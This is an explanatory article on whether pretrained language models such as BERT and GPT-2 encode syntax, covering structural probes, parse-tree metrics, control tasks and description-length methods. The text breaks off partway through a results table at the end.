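# Do pretrained language models encode syntax? What probing shows, and whether adding parse trees helps

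## Background: syntax trees, hidden states and three separate questions

Syntax is how a language combines words into phrases and sentences. Linguists usually draw a sentence's structure as a tree, because words group into small units, which group into larger ones. A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or upcoming words from a large body of raw text, without being shown any trees. Since 2019, researchers have been able to extract approximate trees from the numbers these models compute. Many studies now examine how good those trees are, whether the models use them, and whether giving a model trees improves it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on the syntactic abilities of one family of models, the transformers, based on a search that ended in July 2025.

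The interest has a practical origin. Until about 2018, many language-processing systems took part of their input from a parser, a separate program that assigns a syntax tree to each sentence. Semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom, is a typical case. *Syntax-aware Neural Semantic Role Labeling with Supertags* (2019) lists systems from 2016 to 2018 that used either the links of a parser tree or the path of links between two words. These systems inherited the parser's mistakes, which were most frequent in foreign languages and unfamiliar kinds of text. In late 2018 Google released BERT, and similar models followed. Given only text as input, they matched or beat the older systems on a wide range of tasks. *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?* (Glavaš and Vulić, 2021) describes parsing as "the beating heart of NLP pipelines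 for decades" (NLP is natural language processing), but it was now unclear whether other systems still needed it. Either the tasks needed less syntax than people had assumed, or the models had learned it from text alone.

There is reason to expect the latter, because training on prediction alone could reward some grasp of syntax. The Stanford NLP Group's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". A likely next sentence has the chef stocking up and returning to the restaurant. An unlikely one has the chef moving on to another store because this one had no food, even though the original contains the words "the store was out of food". A model that links "was" to "chef" rather than "store" will predict the continuation better.

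### Dependency trees and constituency trees

A dependency tree shows a sentence's structure as links from each word to the word it depends on. The sentence "The dogs near the cat bark" has five links: The–dogs, dogs–bark, dogs–cat, near–cat and the–cat. The verb "bark" depends on nothing and is the root of the tree. Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), requires every word except the root to depend on exactly one word, with a single path leading to it from the root. A tree over *n* words therefore has *n* − 1 links.

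*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021) defines the syntactic distance between two words as the number of steps from one to the other along the tree. It can differ a good deal from the distance in the sentence:

| Word | Depends on | Relation | Distance from "bark" in the sentence | Distance from "bark" in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | dogs | determiner | 5 | 2 |
| dogs | bark | subject | 4 | 1 |
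| near | cat | case marker | 3 | 3 |
| the | cat | determiner | 2 | 3 |
| cat | dogs | modifier | 1 | 2 |

English agreement follows the syntax tree here. The verb is "bark" rather than "barks" because its subject is the plural "dogs", four words back, even though "cat" is right next to the verb. A noun like "cat", which sits between the subject and the verb and could be mistaken for the subject, is called an attractor.

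Some of these links are matters of convention. Many linguists would attach "near" to "dogs" and "cat" to "near", since the preposition introduces the phrase. The links above follow Universal Dependencies, a community project that annotates many languages by one set of guidelines. Its scheme connects content words directly and makes function words their dependents, as *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) explains. The project's description, *Universal Dependencies v2* (2020), acknowledges that the dependency status of prepositions, determiners and other function words is controversial. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, links "dogs" to "cat" through the preposition. The choice of scheme affects results, because any score for syntax measures agreement with a particular annotation. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) cites a comparison in which trees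 read from BERT and from ELMo, a slightly older model, agreed better with Universal Dependencies than with the rival scheme in most languages.

A constituency tree shows the same sentence as phrases nested inside larger phrases. In the small English grammar that Jurafsky and Martin use for teaching, the example comes out, slightly abbreviated, as

(S (NP The (Nom dogs (PP near (NP the cat)))) (VP bark))

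where S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase, Nom a noun with its modifiers, PP a prepositional phrase and VP a verb phrase. The evidence for such groupings is that the words in them behave as a unit. "They" can replace "The dogs near the cat" and leave a good sentence. No single word can stand in for "the cat bark", although those three words also sit side by side, because they do not form a phrase. The subject relation, which the dependency tree states as one link, is only implicit here: the reader has to find the noun phrase directly under S and then the main noun inside it.

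Syntax trees matter for meaning because the same sentence can have two trees, each with a different meaning. Jurafsky and Martin use Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" as an example. The speaker is wearing the pajamas if "in my pajamas" belongs to the verb phrase, and the elephant is wearing them if it belongs to the noun phrase.

### Treebanks and UUAS

Researchers check whether a tree is correct by comparing it with one from a treebank, a corpus whose sentences are annotated with syntax trees. Annotators either draw these trees by hand or, more often, correct a parser's output. The Penn Treebank, which includes collections in English, Arabic and Chinese, contains constituency trees. Universal Dependencies contains almost 200 dependency treebanks in more than 100 languages, which share a set of 37 relations.

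The reference trees are not always correct. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the most widely used English dependency treebanks were converted automatically from constituency treebanks, and the conversion cannot produce the crossing links that some sentences need. In "JetBlue canceled our flight this morning which was already late", the link from "flight" to "late" crosses the one from "canceled" to "morning", so a converted treebank will contain the wrong tree for this sentence.

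The usual measure of agreement between a predicted tree and the treebank's tree is the undirected unlabelled attachment score (UUAS), the share of the true links that the predicted tree contains. For the example sentence, a method that simply links each word to the next predicts The–dogs, dogs–near, near–the, the–cat and cat–bark. Two of the five true links are among these, so its UUAS is 40%, even though it uses no knowledge of English. Any score used as evidence of syntax in a language model has to beat a baseline of this sort.

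A better tree, whose only mistake is linking "bark" to "cat" instead of "dogs", has a UUAS of 80%. But the link it misses is the one that determines whether the verb should be "bark" or "barks". UUAS weighs all links equally, and many of them, such as the link between "the" and the noun after it, are easy.

UUAS is also more lenient than the measures for ordinary parsers. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS) is the share of words that the predicted tree makes depend on the right word, so direction counts. The labelled version (LAS) also requires the right relation. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a six-word sentence in which a parser attaches five words correctly but only four with the correct relation, for a UAS of 5/6 and an LAS of 2/3. UUAS ignores both direction and relation. Much of the work on language models uses it because the structural probe gives only distances. The probe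 is a linear map under which squared distances between a model's vectors approximate distances in the dependency tree. The distance between "dogs" and "bark" is the same in either direction, and, as *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) notes, it does not encode which relation holds between them.

### What a transformer computes

BERT, GPT-2 and Llama are all transformers, a design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe in detail. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. Each layer outputs a new vector for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer.

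The versions of BERT that Glavaš and Vulić used have 12 layers, and each hidden state is a vector of 768 numbers. "The dogs near the cat bark" produces 6 × 12 = 72 hidden states if each word is one token, not counting the special markers that BERT adds at either end. BERT's tokenizer splits rarer words into several tokens. Treebanks annotate whole words, so researchers commonly average the vectors of a word's tokens to get one vector per word.

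At the bottom of the stack, the vector for "bark" is the same whether dogs or seals are barking, or a tree has bark. Attention is the part of each layer that brings in the context. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer of 2017. (Linguists also call the word that another word depends on its "head". The two usages have nothing to do with each other.) An attention head derives three vectors from each token's current vector: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *j* in view, scales the results, and converts them into positive weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. Its output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values:

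outputᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · valueⱼ

An attention head in which "bark" attends mostly to "dogs" would carry information about the subject to the verb's position. The layer combines the outputs of its attention heads, adds them to the token's vector, and passes the result through a small feedforward network that treats each token separately. No part of this design stores a tree, so if there is one, it has to lie in the attention weights or in how the hidden states relate to one another.

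Models differ in which tokens an attention head can attend to. BERT was trained to fill in missing words using the words on both sides, so it can use the whole sentence, and its hidden state for "dogs" can already reflect the "bark" that comes later. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and Meta's Llama models predict the next word and can't attend to later words. Their hidden state for "dogs" is therefore the same however the sentence ends, and the link between "dogs" and "bark" can appear only once the model reaches "bark". To predict "bark", the model uses its hidden state at "cat", the word just before it, so information about the plural "dogs" must already have reached that position.

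This difference affects how far findings carry over from one kind of model to the other. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 59% of the studies looked only at models that see the whole sentence, 28% only at models that predict the next word, and 13% at both. BERT alone accounted for 30% of all results. Next-word models have dominated more recent work, as they have the field at large, but much of the evidence people cite about syntax in language models still comes from BERT.

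### Recoverable, used, or worth adding

People who claim that a model "knows syntax" tend to conflate three questions: whether syntax can be recovered from the hidden states, whether the model uses it, and whether adding explicit syntax trees improves the model.

To test whether a model's hidden states contain syntax, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts a linguistic property from another model's frozen hidden states. If the probe can predict the link dogs–bark in sentences it did not see in training, the hidden states contain that information in some form. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) describes the usual inference from a probe's success, which is that the model implicitly encodes syntax. The Stanford NLP Group, whose members devised the structural probe, argues more cautiously that a probe shows only that a model encodes something in a way this probe can extract.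 The group treats that result as a proxy for what the model has learned. A failed probe is also inconclusive, since the information may be present in a form that the probe is too simple to extract.

Suppose a probe finds the link dogs–bark in GPT-2's hidden states, and GPT-2, given "The dogs near the cat", assigns a higher probability to "bark" than to "barks". (The two versions of the sentence form a minimal pair, meaning that they differ in one detail and only one is grammatical.) GPT-2 may be finding the subject and making the verb agree with it, but a cruder rule, "copy the number of the first noun", would give the same answer. That rule fails on "Near the dogs the cat barks", where the first noun is plural and the verb singular, but it works on many English sentences. A model could follow this rule while its hidden states also contained a correct tree that had no effect on the output.

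To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to change the hidden states so that the information about the subject points to "cat", leave the rest alone as far as possible, and check whether the model shifts towards "barks". If it does, the model uses that information. If it still predicts "bark", this prediction does not depend on what the probe found. Such experiments are much rarer than probes and tests of behaviour. Graichen and colleagues count interventions in only 19% of the studies. There is therefore far more evidence that syntax can be recovered than that models use it.

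Even a successful intervention would not show whether adding parser trees helps. A model that already relies on the link between "dogs" and "bark" gains nothing from a parser tree that contains the same link, and it may do worse if the parser has attached "bark" to "cat". The benefit also depends on the task. A program that sorts product reviews into favourable and unfavourable can often manage without identifying the subject of each verb. To test directly whether explicit syntax helps, Glavaš and Vulić trained BERT and similar models to parse before training them on language-understanding tasks, and found that the extra step had only small, inconsistent effects.

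An improvement would also need checking, because it could come from the extra training that adding trees involves. The gains Glavaš and Vulić saw came when they taught a multilingual model to parse a language other than English, then trained it on a task in English and tested it on that task in the other language. Further training on ordinary prediction, without trees, produced comparable gains.

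## Training a probe to read parse trees from hidden states

Much of the evidence that syntax can be recovered from hidden states comes from the structural probe and later probes based on it. Earlier probes mostly tested for single properties, such as a word's part of speech. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) tested for the whole dependency tree. They kept the language model fixed and trained only a linear map, shared across all sentences, to transform the hidden states so that the distances between words matched their distances in the tree.

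### The map B and its training

Hidden states contain a great deal besides syntax. The vector for "bark" has to reflect that it means a noise and not part of a tree, for instance, so there is no reason for the raw distance between two hidden states to match their distance in the syntax tree. The probe therefore multiplies each hidden state *h* by a matrix *B*, which stretches some directions of the space and shrinks or discards others. It then takes the squared distance between the results:

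d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Each hidden state in BERT-base, the 12-layer version, has 768 numbers. A matrix *B* with 64 rows reduces these to 64, so the whole probe has 64 × 768, or about 49,000, adjustable values.

The training data are sentences from a treebank. For each pair of words, the target is their distance in the treebank's tree, d_T(i, j). "The dogs near the cat bark" has 15 such pairs. The loss for a sentence of *n* words is the average gap between target and prediction:

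loss = (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² |

Dividing by *n*² keeps long sentences, which have many more pairs, from dominating the total loss. Gradient descent then adjusts *B* to reduce that loss over all training sentences. The same *B* has to work for every sentence, and the test uses sentences that were not in the training data.

### Why squared distance suits trees

If "bark" is at (0,0), "dogs" at (1,0) and "The" at (1,1), the squared distance from "bark" to "dogs" is 1, and so is the one from "dogs" to "The". The squared distance from "bark" to "The" is 1² + 1² = 2, which is the number of links between them. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths of the two links add up because the links are at right angles.

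Every further link needs a new perpendicular direction. "Cat" goes to (1,0,1), which is 1 away from "dogs" and 2 away from both "bark" and "The". "Near" and "the" take one more direction each, so the six words fit exactly into five dimensions. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) proved in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* that this construction fits any tree of *n* words into *n* − 1 dimensions.

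Ordinary distance does not work even for four of these words. "Bark" and "The" would each have to be 1 away from "dogs" and 2 away from each other, which puts all three on a straight line with "dogs" in the middle. "Cat" would also have to be 1 away from "dogs" and 2 away from "bark", so it would land on the same point as "The", even though the two words are two links apart in the tree. Hewitt and Manning had found that squared distance gave better results but left the reason as an open question.

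A 64-dimensional probe can't give every parse-tree link in the language its own perpendicular direction, but nearly perpendicular directions are enough, and Coenen and colleagues point out that two random directions in a high-dimensional space usually are nearly perpendicular. The fit in a real model is still rough. Every link should have a squared length of 1, but in the 24-layer BERT-large they found averages from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

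### From distances to a tree

To turn the predicted distances into a tree, Hewitt and Manning computed the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. Prim's algorithm, a standard method, starts from any word and repeatedly adds the remaining word closest to one already in the tree. Starting from "bark" with correct distances, it adds "dogs", then "The" and "cat", then "near" and "the". *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the order of the distances is enough to determine the tree, so the predicted distances can be too large or too small and still give the right links.

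This tree has no root and its links have no direction. To find both, Hewitt and Manning trained a second probe to predict each word's depth, the number of links between the word and the root. This probe has its own matrix B, trained so that the squared length ‖Bhᵢ‖² of each word's projected vector matches its depth, which is 0 for "bark", 1 for "dogs", 2 for "The" and "cat", and 3 for "near" and "the". The word with the smallest predicted depth is the root, and in each link the deeper word depends on the other. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combined the two probes to produce directed trees.

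### The original results

Hewitt and Manning tested BERT and ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018, on newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank. They also ran the probe on three inputs that contain useful information about the words but no syntax learned from context: ELMo's vectors for isolated words, an average of those vectors weighted toward nearby words, and the isolated-word vectors after passing through an untrained network with ELMo's architecture.

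| Source of the tree | UUAS (%) | Root found (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo's vectors for isolated words | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Weighted average of those vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Untrained network | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 88.0 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 90.1 |

The comparison with the untrained network is the most informative one here. It has the same size and design as the trained one, and the probe gets the same training, yet the score is 17 points below ELMo's and almost 23 below BERT-large's. Most of what the probe recovers from BERT must therefore come from BERT's own training. But the untrained network's 59.8% is well above the 48.9% for linking neighbours, so some of the score comes from the probe making good use of word identity and word order. (Control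 tasks, in which a probe has to learn arbitrary labels, measure more directly how much a probe can learn by itself.)

The hidden states also encode syntax in relatively few dimensions. Scores stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 rows in *B*, although the hidden states have 768 or 1,024 dimensions.

### What a high average can hide

A tree that wrongly links "bark" to "cat" instead of "dogs" still gets 4 of the running example's 5 links right, and small errors in a probe's distances can produce that tree. Suppose the probe puts "bark" 1.4 away from "dogs" (the target is 1) and 1.2 away from "cat" (the target is 2), and gets the other 13 pairs exactly right. The loss for the sentence is only about 0.07, but "cat" is now the closest word to "bark", so the spanning tree has the wrong subject. The tree's UUAS is 80%, which is about BERT-base's average, so a probe could reach that average even if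 it got the subject wrong in every sentence of this kind.

Probes recover the link between a verb and its subject less reliably than some other links, including the one between a verb and its object. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate score for each relation in the Penn Treebank, using BERT, two of its successors, GPT-2 and the six-billion-parameter GPT-J. The probes did best on links within fixed expressions and on the auxiliary verbs of passives. They did worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". The distance between the two words explains part of these differences, but how often a relation occurs does not.

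The Stanford NLP Group published trees that a probe read from BERT-large for four sentences with a singular subject and a growing number of plural nouns (attractors) before the verb. The trees contained errors no parser would make, such as attaching "the" to a verb, but the subject and verb stayed close together in all four. They mostly stayed close even when the verb was wrongly plural, so the probe was probably not just pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. This evidence is direct but slight, since it covers only four sentences, and the probe had an advantage over a model predicting the verb because BERT had already seen the verb.

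UUAS only measures whether the probe finds which words are direct neighbours in the tree, but the probe is trained to predict the distance between every pair of words. Hewitt and Manning therefore also reported the rank correlation between true and predicted distances over all pairs, which was 0.86 for layer 15 of BERT-large, 0.73 for the untrained network and 0.58 for a baseline that links each word to the next one in the sentence.

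### Orthogonal and non-linear probes

Any matrix *B* is equivalent to a rotation, a rescaling of each axis and a second rotation, which can be dropped because it doesn't change distances. In *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020) later trained the remaining rotation and scaling factors separately. On BERT-large, their orthogonal probe had a UUAS of 82.5%, against 82.3% for the original. It was also slightly worse at memorising random trees, which is an advantage because a probe is meant to detect structure already in the hidden states.

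The main benefit is that the scaling factors show which axes matter. Most of them shrank to zero, and 189 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough for distances in the dependency tree. Limisiewicz and Mareček then trained one shared rotation for several structures at once, with separate scaling factors for each. One was WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, with "dog" under "animal". In layer 16, the probe used 126 dimensions for syntactic distance and 131 for distance in WordNet, with no overlap. But syntax shared 23 dimensions with the words' positions in the sentence. This makes sense because many syntactic links join adjacent words, but it means the probe's "syntactic" dimensions are not purely syntactic.

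*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* asked whether a linear map misses part of the syntax. It replaced the squared distance x = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² with

2 − 2 exp(−x / 2σ²)

where σ sets the scale. This is the distance that belongs to the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, and it adds no trainable values. On multilingual BERT, it improved UUAS in all six languages tested, from 58.0% to 62.8% in English and from 48.5% to 57.0% in Tamil. The paper concludes that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly. It suggests that the RBF kernel fits well because it resembles the formula for attention weights, which also contains an exponential.

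The conclusion doesn't follow from the scores. The RBF distance always increases with *x*, so for any given *B* it ranks word pairs in the same order as the linear probe and gives the same minimum spanning tree. The improvement must come from training, which arrives at a different *B*. A likely reason, which the paper mentions, is that the RBF distance levels off for words that are far apart, so training concentrates on close pairs, which are the ones UUAS counts. The rank correlation over all pairs improved in only three of the six languages.

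The improvement has also been hard to confirm. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, could not reproduce the original probes because they found the description of the distance unclear. Their simplified RBF version raised UUAS on the last layer from 66.7% to 69.7% for BERT-base, but only from 60.1% to 60.8% for BERT-large.

*Probing BERT in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2021) measures distances in a curved space rather than a Euclidean one. It argues that Euclidean probes may underestimate how much syntax BERT encodes because Euclidean space is unsuited to trees. The proof by Coenen and colleagues limits this argument, since squared Euclidean distance can represent any tree exactly if there are enough dimensions. A curved space might still need fewer dimensions.

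### Adding the type and direction of a link

A structural probe gives only the distances between words in the parse tree, which are the same for "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat". Early results suggested, though, that the type of link can be recovered too. Coenen and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the attention weights between two tokens in BERT-base, using one weight from each of its 144 attention heads. One classifier detected with 85.8% accuracy whether the tokens were linked, compared with 50% for guessing. Another picked the right one of 30 relations for 71.9% of linked pairs.

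*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduces a probe that produces complete labelled trees. It adds to *B* a second matrix that gives each word a probability for each of the 37 relations it could have to the word it depends on, including "root". The word with the highest probability for "root" becomes the root. The tree then grows outwards from there, as in Prim's algorithm, with every link pointing away from the root. In the running example, the probe would have to label "bark" as the root and "dogs" as a subject, and find that "dogs" is the word closest to "bark".

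This probe's trees have labels and directions, so they can be compared with a real parser's. Across 13 languages, the probe attached 67% of words to the correct head (UAS), and 60% with the correct relation as well (LAS). A full parser built on the same multilingual BERT reached 91% and 88%. The parser had the advantage of 183 million trainable parameters, including all of BERT's, compared with the probe's 127,000. A linear map can therefore recover much of the tree from the frozen hidden states, but its trees are far less accurate than the parser's.

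When a language has no treebank, developers can train a parser on another language and apply it to this one, but the results depend heavily on which language they choose. The probe can help them choose, and it takes little compute. Given two candidate treebanks, the one on which the probe did better was also better for the full parser an estimated 94% of the time.

*A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* introduces the polar probe, which uses a single matrix B to identify links, their types, and the roles of the linked words. The length of the difference vector B(hᵢ − hⱼ) indicates whether two words are linked, as before, and its direction indicates the type of link. A second loss term pushes the difference vectors of two links to be parallel if the links have the same type and perpendicular otherwise. To label a new link, the probe compares its direction with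 the average direction for each relation. If the vector points the opposite way from a relation's average, the roles of the two words are reversed.

With this probe, links of the same type were better aligned than links of different types about 95% of the time. The figure was 80% for raw hidden states and 74% for the original structural probe, which was not trained to align links by type. It was 50%, no better than chance, for a polar probe trained on an untrained model. Adding the labels did not change UUAS. The best results again needed only about 128 dimensions.

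The polar probe's LAS on English web text was 70.2% for BERT-large, 62.9% for Llama 2 and 60.6% for Mistral. Llama 2 and Mistral are next-word models from 2023 with seven billion parameters each, about twenty times as many as BERT-large. Their hidden states can't reflect later words, which leaves the probe with less information, so their lower scores don't necessarily mean that they learned less syntax.

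### One syntactic subspace for many languages

Multilingual BERT (mBERT) learned from text in 104 languages, with no indication of how the languages correspond. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) applied the structural probe to mBERT in 11 of those languages. The average UUAS was 76.8%, compared with 47.9% for simply linking each word to the next and 52.9% for a version of the model whose layers had random weights. Scores ranged from 66.3% in Chinese to 83.7% in Czech.

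They then tested each language with a probe trained only on trees from the other ten. The average fell only to 70.4%, keeping about 70% of the improvement over the better baseline, so the dimensions that encode syntax in one language largely encode it in the others. Transfer was uneven. English fell from 80.1% to 68.9%, and Chinese fell to 51.3%, only 7 points above its baseline.

Similar word order could explain such transfer, so Chi and colleagues tested this with adjectives, which in French come before the noun in some cases and after it in others. A probe trained on English, where adjectives nearly always come before the noun, recovered 90% of the French links in which the adjective comes after. A probe trained on Arabic, where adjectives nearly always come after the noun, recovered 83% of the French links in which the adjective comes before. Both probes did about as well on the unfamiliar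 order as on the familiar one. At least for this relation, then, the shared dimensions represent more than word order.

The probe may also capture the type of grammatical relation between words, which it was not trained on. When Chi and colleagues plotted the difference vectors of linked words, the vectors formed clusters that largely matched the relations in Universal Dependencies, with subjects separate from objects, for example. Links from different languages fell into the same clusters. Some groupings were not ones a linguist would choose. Adjectives before the noun formed a different cluster from adjectives after it, and articles at the start of a sentence were separate from other articles. The clusters are only suggestive, because they appeared with one method of drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, but a simpler method showed no clear pattern.

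### Which layers, and in what order

Layers at or slightly above the middle consistently give the best trees. For English BERT, Hewitt and Manning got their best scores from layer 7 of 12 and layer 15 of 24. Chi and colleagues found layers 7 and 8 of 12 best in mBERT, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found layer 6 best for the links and layer 7 for their labels. The polar probe did best at layer 16 in all three models tested. In BERT-large, Limisiewicz and Mareček found that word position was easiest to recover in the lower layers, WordNet distance somewhat higher, and syntax higher still.

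The choice of layer matters when comparing studies. *A Non-Linear Structural Probe* reports a score of 58% in English for a linear probe on mBERT's last layer, while Chi and colleagues got 80% from layer 7. The studies also used different amounts of training data, so the choice of layer may not explain the whole gap. Still, a low score on the last layer is weak evidence of how much syntax a model encodes overall.

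A single score per layer doesn't show which parts of the tree appear first. *Derivational Probing* (2025) separates the links between the main verb and its direct dependents from the links inside each phrase. In the running example, dogs–bark is the only link of the first kind, and the other four lie inside the subject phrase. The method trains a probe for each layer ℓ on a weighted mix of all layers up to that one, and records the UUAS, S(ℓ), for each kind of link. It then computes the "expected layer", which is the average layer weighted by how much each one improves the score:

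E = Σ ℓ · (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1)) / Σ (S(ℓ) − S(ℓ−1))

For instance, if the score starts at 30% and rises to 50%, 80% and 90% over three layers, the improvements are 20, 30 and 10 points. The expected layer is then (1·20 + 2·30 + 3·10)/60, or about 1.8.

In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links to the main verb. BERT seems to build "the dogs near the cat" first and attach it to "bark" later, much as some parsers do. In GPT-2, both kinds of link developed at about the same pace. The experiment used only single-clause English sentences from Wikipedia, and the reference trees came from a parser, so the parser's mistakes were counted as correct.

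*Derivational Probing* also compares these timings with BERT's errors on sentences like "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes". In the sentences BERT-base got wrong, the links to the main verb formed too early, and in those BERT-large got wrong, they formed too late. The paper infers that there is an optimal range of layers for linking subject and verb. The evidence is thin, because BERT-base got only 16 of 1,000 sentences wrong and BERT-large only 17, and the two models show opposite patterns. In both of the errors that the paper illustrates, the subject and the other noun are plural ("The consultants behind the architects avoid spicy dishes"), so linking the verb to the wrong noun would still have produced the right verb form and cannot have caused the error. Only an intervention on the hidden states could show whether the timing matters.

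## Whether a high probe score shows that the model knows syntax

Researchers train a probe on thousands of annotated trees before testing it. Its score could therefore be high either because the hidden states already contain the tree or because the probe has learned to work out the tree from simpler information, such as the words and their order. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the hidden states preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. A parser that takes plain words as input also learns to produce trees, but its accuracy isn't evidence that a list of words encodes a tree.

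Hewitt and Manning's comparison with an untrained network partly addresses this problem. Researchers have since proposed several other checks, and some argue there is no real difference between a probe finding syntax in the model and learning syntax itself.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task has the same inputs and possible outputs as the real task, but arbitrary answers. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. For dependency links, they gave each word one of three rules at random: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. In "The dogs near the cat bark", "near" might attach to "bark" and "dogs" to itself, and "dogs" would then attach to itself in every other sentence too. Syntax is no help with these answers, so a probe has to memorise them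 word by word. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table shows some of the results for the first layer of ELMo. The bilinear probe scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The other probes are small neural networks, except those labeled "linear".

| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
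|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tags | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tags | One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Links | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Links | One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Links | Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The first two probes tag equally well, but the second can also memorise nearly all the arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it mostly didn't help.

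The results for links look worse, but they are harder to interpret. The control task for links is easier, because the probe chooses among three rules rather than 45 tags. Memorising one answer per word also can't explain success on real links, because "dogs" depends on different words in different sentences. A probe could instead learn general rules, such as attaching "the" to the next noun, and a control task with arbitrary answers doesn't test for that. Running the probe on an untrained network is a better check. Hewitt and Liang's bilinear probe still found 79.9% of the links on such a network, about 10 points less than on ELMo's first layer.

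Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Probes predicted real tags more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% vs. 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 vs. 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there and often reveals the tag.

The method has drawn several objections. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) ask why memorisation should count against a probe, since learning a language involves memorising many words. They also note that the best possible solution to a control task is a lookup table with no trained parameters, which makes the task unlike anything in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for a high control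 score. Its method, which replaces the separate classifier with prompts, got 74.5% on random tags, although other tests had suggested that the prompting method itself learned very little. Hidden states encode word identity, which is all that a control task requires, so a high control score may partly reflect the hidden states.

### Description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes a probe to reach a given accuracy. In its setup, a sender has both the hidden states and the correct labels, a receiver has only the hidden states, and the sender must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible. If the labels follow a simple pattern in the hidden states, a probe can learn it from few examples, and the remaining labels then take few bits to send.

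In the "online" version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. For the first block there is no probe yet, so each label costs log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | hidden states in block i + 1)

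where t₁ is the size of the first block and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are 80 words and four possible labels, and two sets of hidden states on which probes end up equally good. On one set the probe learns early, and on the other late:

| Words | Early: probability of the right label | Early: bits | Late: probability of the right label | Late: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
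| 1–10 | 0.25 | 20 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 11–20 | 0.5 | 10 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 21–40 | 0.84 | 5 | 0.5 | 20 |
| 41–80 | 0.84 | 10 | 0.84 | 10 |
| Total | | 45 | | 70 |

The final accuracy could be the same in both cases, but the second code is over half as long again.

A second version, the variational code, includes the probe's weights as well as the labels, so a more complicated probe makes the code longer. Minimising the code's length also prunes the probe. In Voita and Titov's experiments on ELMo, probes for real tags kept between 33 and 75 units in each hidden layer, while probes for random tags kept between 137 and 481.

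Their most striking result is for ELMo's vectors for isolated words, where a standard probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). The online code for the random tags was still much longer, at 302 kilobits against 173. Across ten probe designs, accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Measuring description length therefore removes much of the need to search for a probe of the right size, which Hewitt and Liang had found difficult.

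Description length is less of an improvement when it comes to separating a trained network from an untrained one. Voita and Titov also tested dependency labels, where the probe sees two linked words and has to name the relation:

| Input to the probe | Accuracy (%) | Online code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
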